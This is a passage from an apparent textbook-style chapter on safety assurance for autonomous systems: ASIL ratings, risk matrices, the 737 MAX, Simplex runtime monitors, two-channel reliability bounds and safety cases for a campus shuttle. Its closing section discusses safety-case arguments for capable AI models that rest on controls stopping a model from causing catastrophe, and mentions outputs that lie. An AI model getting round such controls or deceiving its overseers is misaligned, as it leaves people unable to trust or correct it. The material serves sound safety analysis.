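ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic faults, also avoids estimating how often software fails. Analysts assume that a function has malfunctioned and rate what could follow on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E1, for very rare driving situations, to E4, for situations that make up more than a tenth of operating time.
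- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99 per cent of people could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90 per cent could.

The standard converts these classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The conversion table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals give QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary development practice is enough. Each ASIL sets how rigorously engineers must design and check the function. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard in military projects, partly because the military standard gives little guidance on which protective measures suit each level of risk.

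Suppose the shuttle's planner does not order braking for a person in its path. The shuttle spends much of its day among pedestrians, so exposure is E4. If nine people in ten step aside, controllability is C2. If one collision in 20 is fatal, an analyst could argue for a severity of S2 or S3, which gives ASIL B or C. An analyst who thinks that students in headphones will step aside less often would choose C3, which raises the rating to ASIL C or D. The same malfunction can thus receive any of the three highest ratings, depending on how the analyst judges severity and controllability.

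Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, applied the method to driverless delivery vans in a depot. A central computer uses sensors around the depot to guide the vans between washing bays, chargers and loading docks. For each function, the researchers asked what would happen if it was missing, excessive, insufficient or intermittent. They identified eight hazards, all of which end with a van hitting a pedestrian:

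- The van loses its own obstacle detection.
- Its brakes fail.
- It accelerates unintentionally.
- It loses its radio link to the depot.
- The link works only intermittently, so instructions arrive late.
- The depot's sensors stop detecting obstacles.
- The depot's computer makes a wrong prediction and sends the van on a bad path.
- The emergency stop is unavailable.

From these they derived six safety goals and rated each in three settings.

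| Safety goal | Below 10 mph, restricted access | 10–25 mph, restricted access | 10–25 mph, open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van detects obstacles independently | QM | QM | B |
| The brakes work despite any single failure | QM | QM | B |
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A | A | C |
| The radio link is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| The depot's sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
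| An emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

Pandey and colleagues recommend starting at low speed with pedestrians kept out, where the requirements are modest. The campus shuttle belongs in the right-hand column, because its top speed is about 15.5 mph and anyone can walk onto its route.

The study shows that a rating can hide gaps and errors in the analysis behind it. It does not list the severity, exposure and controllability classes for each hazard, so readers cannot check the results. Pandey and colleagues explain the B ratings for obstacle detection and brakes on the grounds that the van's automatic emergency braking gives some control. But that system cannot help if the brakes have failed, or if the van has lost the obstacle detection that triggers it. They also let a van continue for 3 seconds after losing its radio link, on the grounds that at 15 mph it covers 10 metres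 in that time, the range of its own sensors. It actually covers about 20 metres.

ISO 26262 also leaves out hazards that arise when everything works as designed. A study of lane-centring systems done for NHTSA followed the standard and excluded perception errors caused by poor lighting. If the shuttle's network fails to detect a student in a dark coat without any malfunction, the engineers have to assess that hazard under ISO 21448, which also covers braking for steam.

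### Where aviation's 10^-9 comes from

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours began as a share of a risk budget. The regulators' guidance starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which about a tenth resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems. New designs were to do no worse, so system failures could cause at most one serious accident in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and divided the budget equally:

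10^-6 × 0.1 / 100 = 10^-9 per hour

A fleet that just met the limit for all 100 conditions would therefore have about one crash every 10 million hours, not one every billion. The number 100 is a convenient assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 conditions, each just meeting the limit, would exceed the total budget tenfold.

The campus could derive a limit for the shuttle in the same way. At the US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, driving 36,500 miles a year would lead to one death in about 2,500 years. Dividing that limit equally among the shuttle's five hazards allows each one death in 12,500 years. The first hazard's estimated 0.04 deaths in ten years is equivalent to one death in 250 years, which is 50 times its share of the limit.

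Engineers can calculate failure rates for hardware and compare them with the limit. If a software failure could be catastrophic, they instead develop the software to Level A, the most demanding of the five levels in DO-178C.

### Who decides and who bears the risk

In the military system, a named official accepts the risk that troops and bystanders bear. The users have a representative in the decision, but the bystanders do not. DeLuca and Vega report that a 2023 change to the standard was part of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. In aviation, the authority sets one limit for everyone, and passengers and people on the ground bear the remaining risk without knowing the figures for a particular aircraft.

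British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer must take a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The heater that keeps snow off one of the shuttle's sensors would cut expected deaths by about 0.036 over ten years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use, the benefit is about £72,000. The employer clearly has to fit a heater that costs a few hundred pounds, but doesn't have to build a £5 million footbridge, even if the bridge would remove the risk entirely.

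Such a calculation could allow a large risk to a few people, so Britain's safety regulator also uses limits for individuals. It treats a yearly chance of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. If the shuttle's risk of 0.004 deaths a year is spread equally across 4,000 people, each faces a risk of one in a million. Someone who crosses the route 100 times as often as the average person faces a risk of one in 10,000. Someone independent should check the figures, because the university pays for precautions and usually does the calculation, while the people who cross the road bear the risk.

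A third rule compares the machine with a human driver. The goal in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average, because the average includes drunk drivers. The shuttle's estimated death rate is ten times the US average, so it would probably fail either test. The comparison is rough, because the US figure includes motorways and the shuttle never leaves a campus.

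The human-driver rule can also hide a transfer of risk from one group of road users to another. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars prevents ten deaths a year among people in cars but causes four more among pedestrians. It saves six lives overall, but pedestrians, who may never have chosen to use it, are worse off. A regulator can guard against this by requiring the cars to match human drivers for each group separately, although that takes more data.

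### When a matrix ranks risks wrongly

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. In the military matrix, a hazard with a 2 × 10^-6 probability of causing $10 million of damage is catastrophic and remote, so its risk is Serious. A hazard with a 9 × 10^-3 probability of causing $900,000 of damage is marginal and occasional, so its risk is Medium. The expected loss is $20 for the first hazard and $8,100 for the second, so a program that dealt with the Serious risk first would spend its money on a risk about 400 times smaller.

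The error arises because each cell covers a wide range; the "remote" row covers a factor of 1,000 in probability. Analysts can also lower a rating by dividing a hazard into parts. A fatal accident with a probability of 2 × 10^-6 is a Serious risk, but if the analyst lists three causes separately, each with a third of that probability, all three are rated Medium. No one then has to accept a Serious risk, even though the total probability of the accident is unchanged.

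Defenders of matrices can reply that a matrix is mainly for deciding who should look at a risk, which needs only a rough sorting. It is also reasonable to worry more about a rare disaster than about frequent small losses, even when the average loss is the same. These are good reasons to use a matrix for assigning decisions, but not for setting priorities when better figures exist. The Department of Defense itself generally prefers representative frequency data to verbal ratings. Defining hazards for the whole system, as Leveson and Thomas recommend, makes it harder to split a hazard into parts whose risks each look small.

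### The pilots Boeing assumed

A rating can also be wrong because an assumption behind it is false. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor that measures the angle of the airflow gave false readings, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Regulators allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours.

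That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the false sensor readings, so the test pilots did not face the many other warnings that the fault set off in the crashes. A congressional investigation later reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

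A small error in such an assumption matters a great deal. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 hours and crews fail to recover one time in 100, the aircraft crashes once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. The controllability class in ISO 26262 and the assumption that nine people in ten step out of the shuttle's way have the same weakness.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. It accepted this risk for a limited time, on behalf of passengers who knew nothing about it, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came a little over four months after the first.

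### Doubt about the analysis

Even a careful analyst may have overlooked something. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that a system fails catastrophically once in a billion hours. They allow a 1 per cent chance that their analysis contains a serious mistake and that the true rate is one in 100,000. The average is:

0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-5 ≈ 10^-7 per hour

This is 100 times the figure in their report, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is mistaken. If they improved the design until the calculated rate was 10^-12, the average would still be about 10^-7. To bring it down to 2 × 10^-9, they would have to be 99.99 per cent sure of the analysis, and few people could justify that much confidence in a judgement about software. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) makes the same point about very small probabilities in general.

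Operation can reveal the bad case fairly quickly. At one failure in 100,000 hours, a fleet has only a 5 per cent chance of operating for 300,000 hours without one. If it does, the engineers' doubt about the analysis falls from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, and the average rate falls to about 6 × 10^-9 per hour. An airline fleet can fly that many hours in a few months, but the campus shuttle would need 82 years. If the analysis was wrong, a failure will probably occur during those hours, with passengers on board.

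The figures of 1 per cent and 10^-5 are judgements, so the average is no more exact than they are. The calculation is still useful because it shows where further work would help. These engineers would gain more from an independent review of the analysis than from another backup computer.

### From a guess to a bound

The estimate of 0.004 deaths a year for the shuttle is a guess, because several of its factors have no evidence to support them. To get an upper bound, the engineers use the highest value the data reasonably allow for each factor, and assume the worst case where they have no data. They also cannot multiply two probabilities as if they were independent unless they have evidence that they are.

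Suppose the engineers have staged 3,000 realistic encounters without a failure to brake. By the rule of three, the failure probability is below 10^-3 per encounter with 95 per cent confidence. At 20 encounters a day, that means at most 7.3 failures a year. Nobody has studied how often people on this campus step aside, so the engineers assume that no one does and that every failure causes a collision. If accident data show that at most one in ten collisions at this speed is fatal, the upper bound is 0.73 deaths a year, about 180 times the original estimate.

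Even this bound holds only if the staged encounters resemble real ones, including those on snowy days. No campus would accept 0.73 deaths a year, although the true figure may well be far lower. Anyone who accepts the shuttle because of the 0.004 figure is therefore relying on the fault tree's probabilities and on pedestrians' reactions, and should know that before signing.

The engineers can lower the bound by staging more encounters or observing how pedestrians react. They can also limit the shuttle's speed, which shortens its stopping distance and makes any collision less severe.

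## Limiting the harm a failure can do

The engineers can lower their upper bound of 0.73 deaths a year by testing the shuttle for longer, but limiting its speed is much easier. If a separate limiter cuts the motor at 25 km/h, no error in the perception network can make the shuttle hit someone at 60 km/h on a flat campus. Engineers need evidence about all 10^20 encounters to bound the probability of a failure, but they may need only a few physical quantities to bound its consequences, such as the shuttle's weight, its top speed and how far it can travel before something stops it.

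This kind of bound limits only direct harm. The size of a missile's warhead limits what the missile can destroy, but not how the other side retaliates. The bound also holds only if the part that enforces it works, so a speed limiter, for example, should be simple and separate from the software it restrains.

### Damage potential

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do if it failed, before a human operator could correct it. It depends on the inherent hazard of the task and its setting, and on the time from failure to correction. A driverless car has a lower inherent hazard on a closed track than on a crowded street, even with identical software.

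How quickly a failure is corrected depends largely on how people control the system. A semi-autonomous system does one task and then waits for a person's approval. A supervised system carries on unless someone intervenes. With a fully autonomous system, nobody can intervene in time, so a failure continues until the task ends or the system runs out of fuel or ammunition.

Scharre compares four weapons for attacking radars, two of them hypothetical, that could all use the same sensor and targeting software.

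| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Possible wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One, close to the intended radar |
| Drone that needs approval (hypothetical) | A person, for each strike | Hours | One for each approval |
| Harpy, a munition that circles and searches | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One, anywhere in a wide area |
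| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The drone | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

If the software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones, a HARM can do little damage because few radars come within its view, but the autonomous drone could attack one friendly radar after another. Limits on time and area also make a wrong attack less likely, because the weapon encounters fewer things it could mistake for a target.

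Scharre counts only correction by a person, but a device can also stop a machine, usually faster. The shuttle's top speed is about 7 metres per second. If it brakes from that speed at 3 m/s² after a delay of t seconds, it travels 7t + 7²/(2 × 3) metres before it stops.

| What stops the shuttle | Delay | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | 0.3 seconds | 2.1 metres | About 10 metres |
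| Remote supervisor | 3 seconds | 21 metres | About 29 metres |
| Nothing until the next passenger stop, 200 metres away | None | None | 200 metres |

The supervisor cannot help a person standing 15 metres ahead, because the shuttle at full speed reaches them in just over two seconds. To stop within 10 metres despite the three-second delay, it would have to travel below 11 km/h. The campus could instead make the shuttle wait for approval at every crossing. That would remove the delay, but the service would be slow, and a supervisor watching late video could still approve a dangerous move, as in the steam example.

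### What a human supervisor can do

People are better at stopping a series of failures than at preventing the first one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a Tornado and an F-18. Scharre points out that human operators took part in both engagements and failed to prevent either, but could halt the system afterwards. A fully autonomous battery might have kept firing at friendly aircraft.

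Someone watching closely can sometimes prevent the first failure too. In 1999 the crew of an American F-15E were steering a weapon by video towards a suspected radar in Serbia. The picture became clear 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer diverted the weapon into an empty field. The officer had only one weapon to guide and a clear view of its target, but a supervisor responsible for 20 shuttles could not expect such good conditions.

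People take much longer to correct a failure if they do not understand what has gone wrong. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, several automatic safety systems and the operators responded within 13 seconds. But a repair tag hid one warning light and another light had failed. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure valve was stuck open.

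The three-second figure in the shuttle's table therefore depends on an attentive supervisor, an obvious problem and a single button to press. If the supervisor looked away for a third of the time, as Uber's operator did in Tempe, the 29-metre limit would not hold in about a third of cases. Scharre writes that a chance to grab the wheel at highway speed in dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control", especially if the driver is not paying attention. Supervision can still limit how long a failure lasts, but the campus should not rely on it during the first few seconds.

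### Writing and enforcing an operating domain

The operating domain reduces the inherent hazard before anything fails. Engineers write it as a list of conditions that the shuttle or its staff can check. For example, the list might specify "visibility of at least 40 metres", which a lidar can test for, instead of "good weather", which is too vague.

| Condition | How the shuttle or its staff check it | What happens if it no longer holds |
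|---|---|---|
| The shuttle is on its mapped route | Satellite position and lidar landmarks match the map | It stops |
| Visibility is at least 40 metres | The lidar detects posts at known distances | It slows down and waits at the next passenger stop |
| The brakes achieve at least 3 m/s² | The shuttle measures how fast it slows at each stop | It lowers its top speed |
| The road has no snow or ice | Staff check the forecast and a road thermometer | It does not set off |

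The last column matters because a vehicle that detects a problem still has to reach what the car industry calls a minimal risk condition. For a shuttle, this usually means standing still out of the way. The Waymo taxi that entered a San Francisco freeway had left its operating domain, and its stop in the right-hand lane created a new danger for the cars behind it.

The limits also need a margin, so that the shuttle can respond before conditions become dangerous. Suppose wet leaves halve its braking to 1.5 m/s². With the half-second reaction time used earlier, it now needs 19.5 metres to stop from 25 km/h instead of 11.5. If it slows to 18 km/h, it can stop within 11 metres. But the shuttle last measured its brakes at the previous passenger stop, so it may reach wet leaves around the next corner before it has slowed down.

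An operating domain can exclude only conditions that someone has thought of and that a person or a sensor can detect. The engineers could exclude fog, but they could hardly exclude "clothing that the perception network fails to recognise", because the shuttle would have to recognise the clothing to detect the condition and stop. Bloomfield and Rushby list "micro-ODDs", which are much smaller operating domains, among the ways to rely less on AI perception. On the campus, the 50 metres around the heating vent might have their own speed limit.

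### Simplex, step by step

A runtime monitor watches the system in operation and takes over when it is about to cross a safety limit. In a design called Simplex, a complex controller does the normal work and a simple backup, which engineers can check thoroughly, stands ready. On the shuttle, the monitor would run through these steps ten times a second:

1. The planner proposes an action, such as continuing at 7 metres per second.
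2. The monitor calculates where the shuttle would be after a tenth of a second of that action.
3. It checks whether the backup could still stop the shuttle from there before it reaches the nearest obstacle.
4. If so, the shuttle carries out the action. If not, the backup applies the brakes.

The shuttle travels 0.7 metres in a tenth of a second, and the automatic stop then takes about 10.3 metres. The backup therefore takes over when there are less than 11 metres of clear road ahead. If it waited until an obstacle was 8 metres away, the shuttle could not stop in time.

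The safety argument works by induction, like the one for following distance. The shuttle starts in a state from which the backup can stop it. Every action the monitor allows leads to another such state, and if the monitor rejects an action, the backup stops the shuttle. The argument would hold even if the planner chose its actions at random, so engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the brakes, but not the planner or the perception network. The monitor also needs a reliable measurement of the clear road ahead.

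*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) obtains that measurement from a lidar and a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network. Geometry guarantees that the algorithm detects an obstacle x metres away if the obstacle is at least kx + b metres tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres. The algorithm is then certain to detect a child one metre tall at up to 40 metres, but it is certain to detect a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only at up to 5 metres. The shuttle would have to stay below 16 km/h to guarantee that it stops for that person.

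### Making the backup less cautious

The earlier version of this design, Perception Simplex, treats every obstacle in view as possibly in the vehicle's path, and its only response is a full stop, so it will often brake for cars parked at the roadside. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. The vehicle then brakes fully for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores those in lanes further away. The safety layer can also pass missed obstacles to the planner, which can then try to steer around them.

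Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified information of this kind. Bansal and colleagues prove that using it does not weaken the original guarantee, as long as the detected lanes are correct and lane detection does not feed into obstacle detection. That guarantee covers only missed obstacles.

The design was tested in a driving simulator, where the neural network was made to overlook a stationary obstacle. Each setting was run ten times, in clear daylight and without traffic.

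| Design | Obstacle in the vehicle's lane | Obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | Collided in every run | Completed every run |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped in every run | Completed 1 run in 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped in every run | Completed 7 runs in 10 |

Neither Simplex design had a collision. The improvement from one completed run to seven is unlikely to be chance, but with only ten runs the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. In a separate simulator test of the messages from the safety layer to the planner, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. The two links have not yet been tested together in one vehicle.

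The experiments assume that obstacles stand still, the sensors work and the lane estimates are correct. If the network misplaces the lane and also misses an obstacle, the new design may ignore an obstacle that the old one would have braked for. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this extra risk and consider it marginal. It could be larger in practice, because lane and obstacle detection use the same cameras and lidar, and glare or snow may impair both.

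### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies a similar idea to human pilots. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness, become disoriented or focus too hard on a target. On its *Auto GCAS* page, Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

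The system uses the aircraft's position and performance and a stored map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. When it must act depends on the speed and angle of the dive. In a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second, the aircraft loses roughly 200 metres of height during the pull-up alone, and another 125 metres for each second it spends rolling beforehand. The pilot can override the system.

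It acts so late because an earlier manoeuvre could interrupt a pilot who was flying low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's fighter units, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. In its first save, in 2014, it pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

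Since then it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who was announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The US Navy will also begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes.

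The count of saves is persuasive, because an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. But it cannot confirm the 98 per cent, which also depends on how many crashes the system failed to prevent. The task is easier than the shuttle's in one important way, because hills do not move and the developers could store the terrain in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a monitor for a self-driving car often needs AI to perceive the traffic around it, and this AI can fail as well.

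### Multiplying two small probabilities

A simple backup can also support a numerical claim about reliability that testing alone could not. Littlewood and Rushby showed this for systems that respond to separate demands, such as a reactor's shutdown system. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, restate the result and extend it to systems that run continuously.

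Suppose channel A does the full job and channel B is a simple backup, and either one can keep the system safe on its own. B is imperfect if its design contains a fault that would make it fail on at least one possible demand. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so:

P(A and B both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

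The last step needs the two events to be independent. B's design is either faulty or sound before the demand arrives. If the engineers already know how often A fails, learning that B is faulty tells them nothing about whether A will fail this time. If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and the probability that B is imperfect is one in 1,000, the system fails on at most one demand in 10 million:

10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7

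By the rule of three, testers can support the figure for A with 30,000 failure-free demands, whereas demonstrating 10^-7 directly would take 30 million. Multiplying two ordinary failure probabilities would be invalid, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. The bound avoids this problem by assuming the worst case, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

The figure for B has to come from judgement. Burns and Littlewood consider software that must finish its calculations on time, and argue that a probability of imperfection below 10^-3 is justifiable if the backup is simple and well tested. They also caution that a published proof can be wrong. In 1994 researchers published a supposedly correct proof for analysing delays on the CAN bus, a network that connects the computers in a car. Manufacturers relied on the analysis for at least 20 million cars before other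 researchers found a flaw in 2007. The flaw turned out not to make any messages late.

Both channels also need correct requirements. If the requirements for both allow the shuttle to ignore objects less than half a metre high, both channels will ignore a person lying on the road.

Multiplying the two figures also requires the engineers' uncertainty about one to be independent of their uncertainty about the other. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that both teams misunderstood the same part of the problem. In that case A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, while otherwise both probabilities are practically zero. The averages are still 10^-4 and 10^-3, but the average of the product is 0.1 × 10^-3 × 10^-2, or 10^-6, which is ten times the product of the averages. Burns and Littlewood argue that the two judgements can be independent for timing, because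 engineers measure A's running times and calculate B's. This is harder to argue for two channels that both have to recognise pedestrians.

### Where the protection runs out

A perfect program can still receive bad data. In the shuttle's fault tree, wet snow covers the sensors of both the main system and the backup in one encounter in 10,000. The shuttle therefore fails to brake at least that often, even if the two-channel bound for the software is 10^-7, which is 1,000 times lower. The engineers could reduce this risk by fitting a different kind of sensor to the backup or keeping the shuttle indoors when it snows.

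The bound also leaves out false alarms. If the monitor makes 360,000 checks in a ten-hour day and wrongly brakes once in a million checks, the vehicle will stop suddenly about every three days, and a standing passenger may fall. Frequent false alarms also tempt companies to weaken or disable the protection, as Uber did with its one-second braking delay. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then react later to real people.

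Simplex also needs a safe state that the backup can reach. A shuttle can usually just stop, though it may block an ambulance. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft away from the ground and then relies on the pilot to keep flying, while Garmin's Autoland lands the aircraft itself. AIN (2026), an aviation news publication, reports that Autoland first activated in service on 20 December, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The pilots stayed conscious but left the system engaged, and it landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. A backup that can land an aircraft is far more complex than one that applies the brakes, so a claim that it is perfect is much harder to defend.

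Scharre argues that thousands of weapons with the same flawed software may all make the same mistake at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do so. Armed forces therefore have to consider the combined damage that all weapons of one type could do. A fleet of weapons could be less likely to fail than human soldiers and still do more harm when it failed.

The two-channel bound can hide this danger. Suppose 200 campuses each run one shuttle that has to brake for someone 20 times a day, or 1.46 million times a year in total. At 10^-7 failures per demand, the fleet would fail about once in seven years on average. But all the shuttles have the same backup design, so if it is faulty in one, it is faulty in all of them. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that these software failures never happen, and a 0.1 per cent chance that they happen up to 146 times a year.

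The damage then depends on how quickly someone recognises the pattern and stops the fleet. If that takes a month after the first failure, about 12 more will follow, but there will probably be none if it takes only a day. A remote command that stops every shuttle would shorten the delay, but an attacker who gained access to it could halt all 200 at once.

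## Arguing that the system is safe enough, and checking after release

The shuttle's engineers now have a proof about the planner, results from brake tests and simulations, a fault tree, an operating domain and a backup controller. The university official who has to approve the service needs a safety case that connects these, showing which result supports which claim and what would follow if a result were wrong.

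### What goes into a safety case

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safety case as claims, evidence and argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings, such as how quickly the brakes slow the shuttle. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment. The argument builds up to a single top claim in steps, each supporting one claim with narrower claims or evidence.

The top claim about the shuttle might be that software version 3.2 can carry passengers on the mapped route, within its operating domain and at up to 25 km/h, with a risk the university has agreed to accept. If the campus adds a second route or installs version 3.3, the claim no longer covers the shuttle, and someone has to decide whether the argument still holds.

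The engineers could support the top claim with one sub-claim for each of the five hazards and another that the list of hazards is complete enough. The table expands the sub-claim for H1, that the shuttle keeps enough distance to stop.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Assumption | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup brakes for any detected obstacle within 11 metres | Proof and code review | The reported distance is correct | The proof leaves out computer crashes |
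| The lidar detects anyone standing or sitting within 11 metres | Geometry, and track tests with dummies | The lens is clean and properly aligned | A person lying down is too low for the guarantee |
| The brakes achieve at least 3 m/s² | Track tests on dry and wet asphalt | Tyres and load resemble those in the tests | Nobody has tested a full cabin on wet leaves |
| The shuttle does not run on snow or ice | Log of staff checks | Staff check the thermometer before each shift | A shaded corner may freeze first |
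| People rarely step out less than 11 metres ahead | Two weeks of video from the route | People will go on behaving as they did then | Students may grow bolder once they trust the shuttle |

The last column is probably the most useful for the official. The lidar guarantee does not cover a person lying 11 metres ahead, so the official can either keep the shuttle below 16 km/h or knowingly rely on the perception network to detect that person.

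### Testing the assumptions

The assumptions and doubts also give testers a manageable list of things to check. They can load the cabin with sandbags, cover a closed road with wet leaves and make 60 stops. If every stop reaches 3 m/s², the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the share of such stops that would fall short. That limit is weak, but the testers also measure how hard the shuttle brakes each time. Results between 4.0 and 4.4 m/s² would show a comfortable margin. A single result of 2.5 m/s² would refute the claim, and the engineers could then lower the speed limit without knowing which of the 10^20 encounters would have ended in a collision.

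Some assumptions are much harder to test. At 500 encounters a day, the two weeks of video contain 7,000 encounters. Even if nobody stepped out within 11 metres in any of them, the rule of three only gives an upper bound on the rate of about one in 2,300 encounters, or one every five days. The engineers would do better to depend less on this assumption, for example by putting up a railing where the pavement is narrow.

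Simulation can help find assumptions that nobody wrote down. ISO 21448 requires engineers to identify triggering conditions, the combinations of circumstances that make a system perform worse than intended. Hodge and colleagues group their simulated failures by triggering condition so that engineers can trace each group to a requirement and cite the result in the safety case. If a student behind a wardrobe causes a failure, the engineers can check which claim in the safety case it contradicts, and if it contradicts none, the argument has a gap.

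### UL 4600 and Waymo's method

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products first published in the United States in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case. Koopman was its principal author. The standard contains long lists of hazards, design issues and common mistakes, and developers must address each item or explain why it does not apply. The lists also cover maintenance, cargo, vandalism and people unconnected with the vehicle. The standard does not set a number of test miles, a pass mark or a particular design. It does require an assessment by someone independent of the developers, and indicators that show after release whether the safety case's claims still hold.

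The lists are valuable because they pass on other people's experience. For example, a team that has never run a shuttle in winter may not think of road salt on a lens. However, the developer still chooses how much risk to call acceptable, and an assessor can confirm that the safety case is complete and well argued without confirming that the vehicle drives well.

Waymo described its method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo groups hazards by whether they come from the system's hardware and software, from how the car drives, or from running the service, such as when a passenger leaves a door open. Reviewers compare the evidence with criteria for these hazards before each major release, then monitor the cars in service to see whether the predictions made before release hold.

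One of Waymo's tests compares its software with a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the road. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver, but Waymo chose it and built the simulation. Its papers explain the method without giving the full evidence for any release, so an outsider can judge whether the method is sensible but not whether a particular version of the software met the benchmark.

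### How far the argument extends to AI

Certifying aircraft software relies on engineers understanding its design in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this level of understanding unattainable for machine learning at present, and they regard the proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative.

They therefore favour what they call the dependability perspective, in which the safety case relies as little as possible on the AI and as much as possible on simpler components that guard it. In the contrasting trustworthiness perspective, developers train, test and restrict the AI until they feel able to claim that it is reliable. Most real systems need some of both. The shuttle's safety case hardly relies on the perception network to stop for a standing person, because the lidar and the backup can do that without it, but it relies heavily on the network to stop for a person lying down.

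This seems the right way to divide the burden, although it may undervalue experience. Waymo's cars depend heavily on neural networks and have few serious crashes, which is evidence that such networks can work well. But that evidence came largely from driving on public roads after release.

General-purpose AI has no stated operating domain, which the shuttle's safety case depends on throughout. Khlaaf proposes to supply one by defining the conditions of use for each application and assessing the risk within them.

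Developers of the most capable models tend instead to base their safety arguments on the model's abilities and the controls around it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument: that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, and that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. The argument from incapacity is the easiest to test, but it may no longer hold when the developer trains a stronger model or gives the old one new tools.

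Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that analysts ask not only what would happen if an output were late, wrong or missing, but also what would happen if it were a lie, biased or offensive. They recommend planning for recovery where engineers cannot prevent every failure, but say that such planning is inadequate for harm that is irreversible or threatens humanity's existence. In those cases, its main use is to give early warning.

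### What the law requires in 2026

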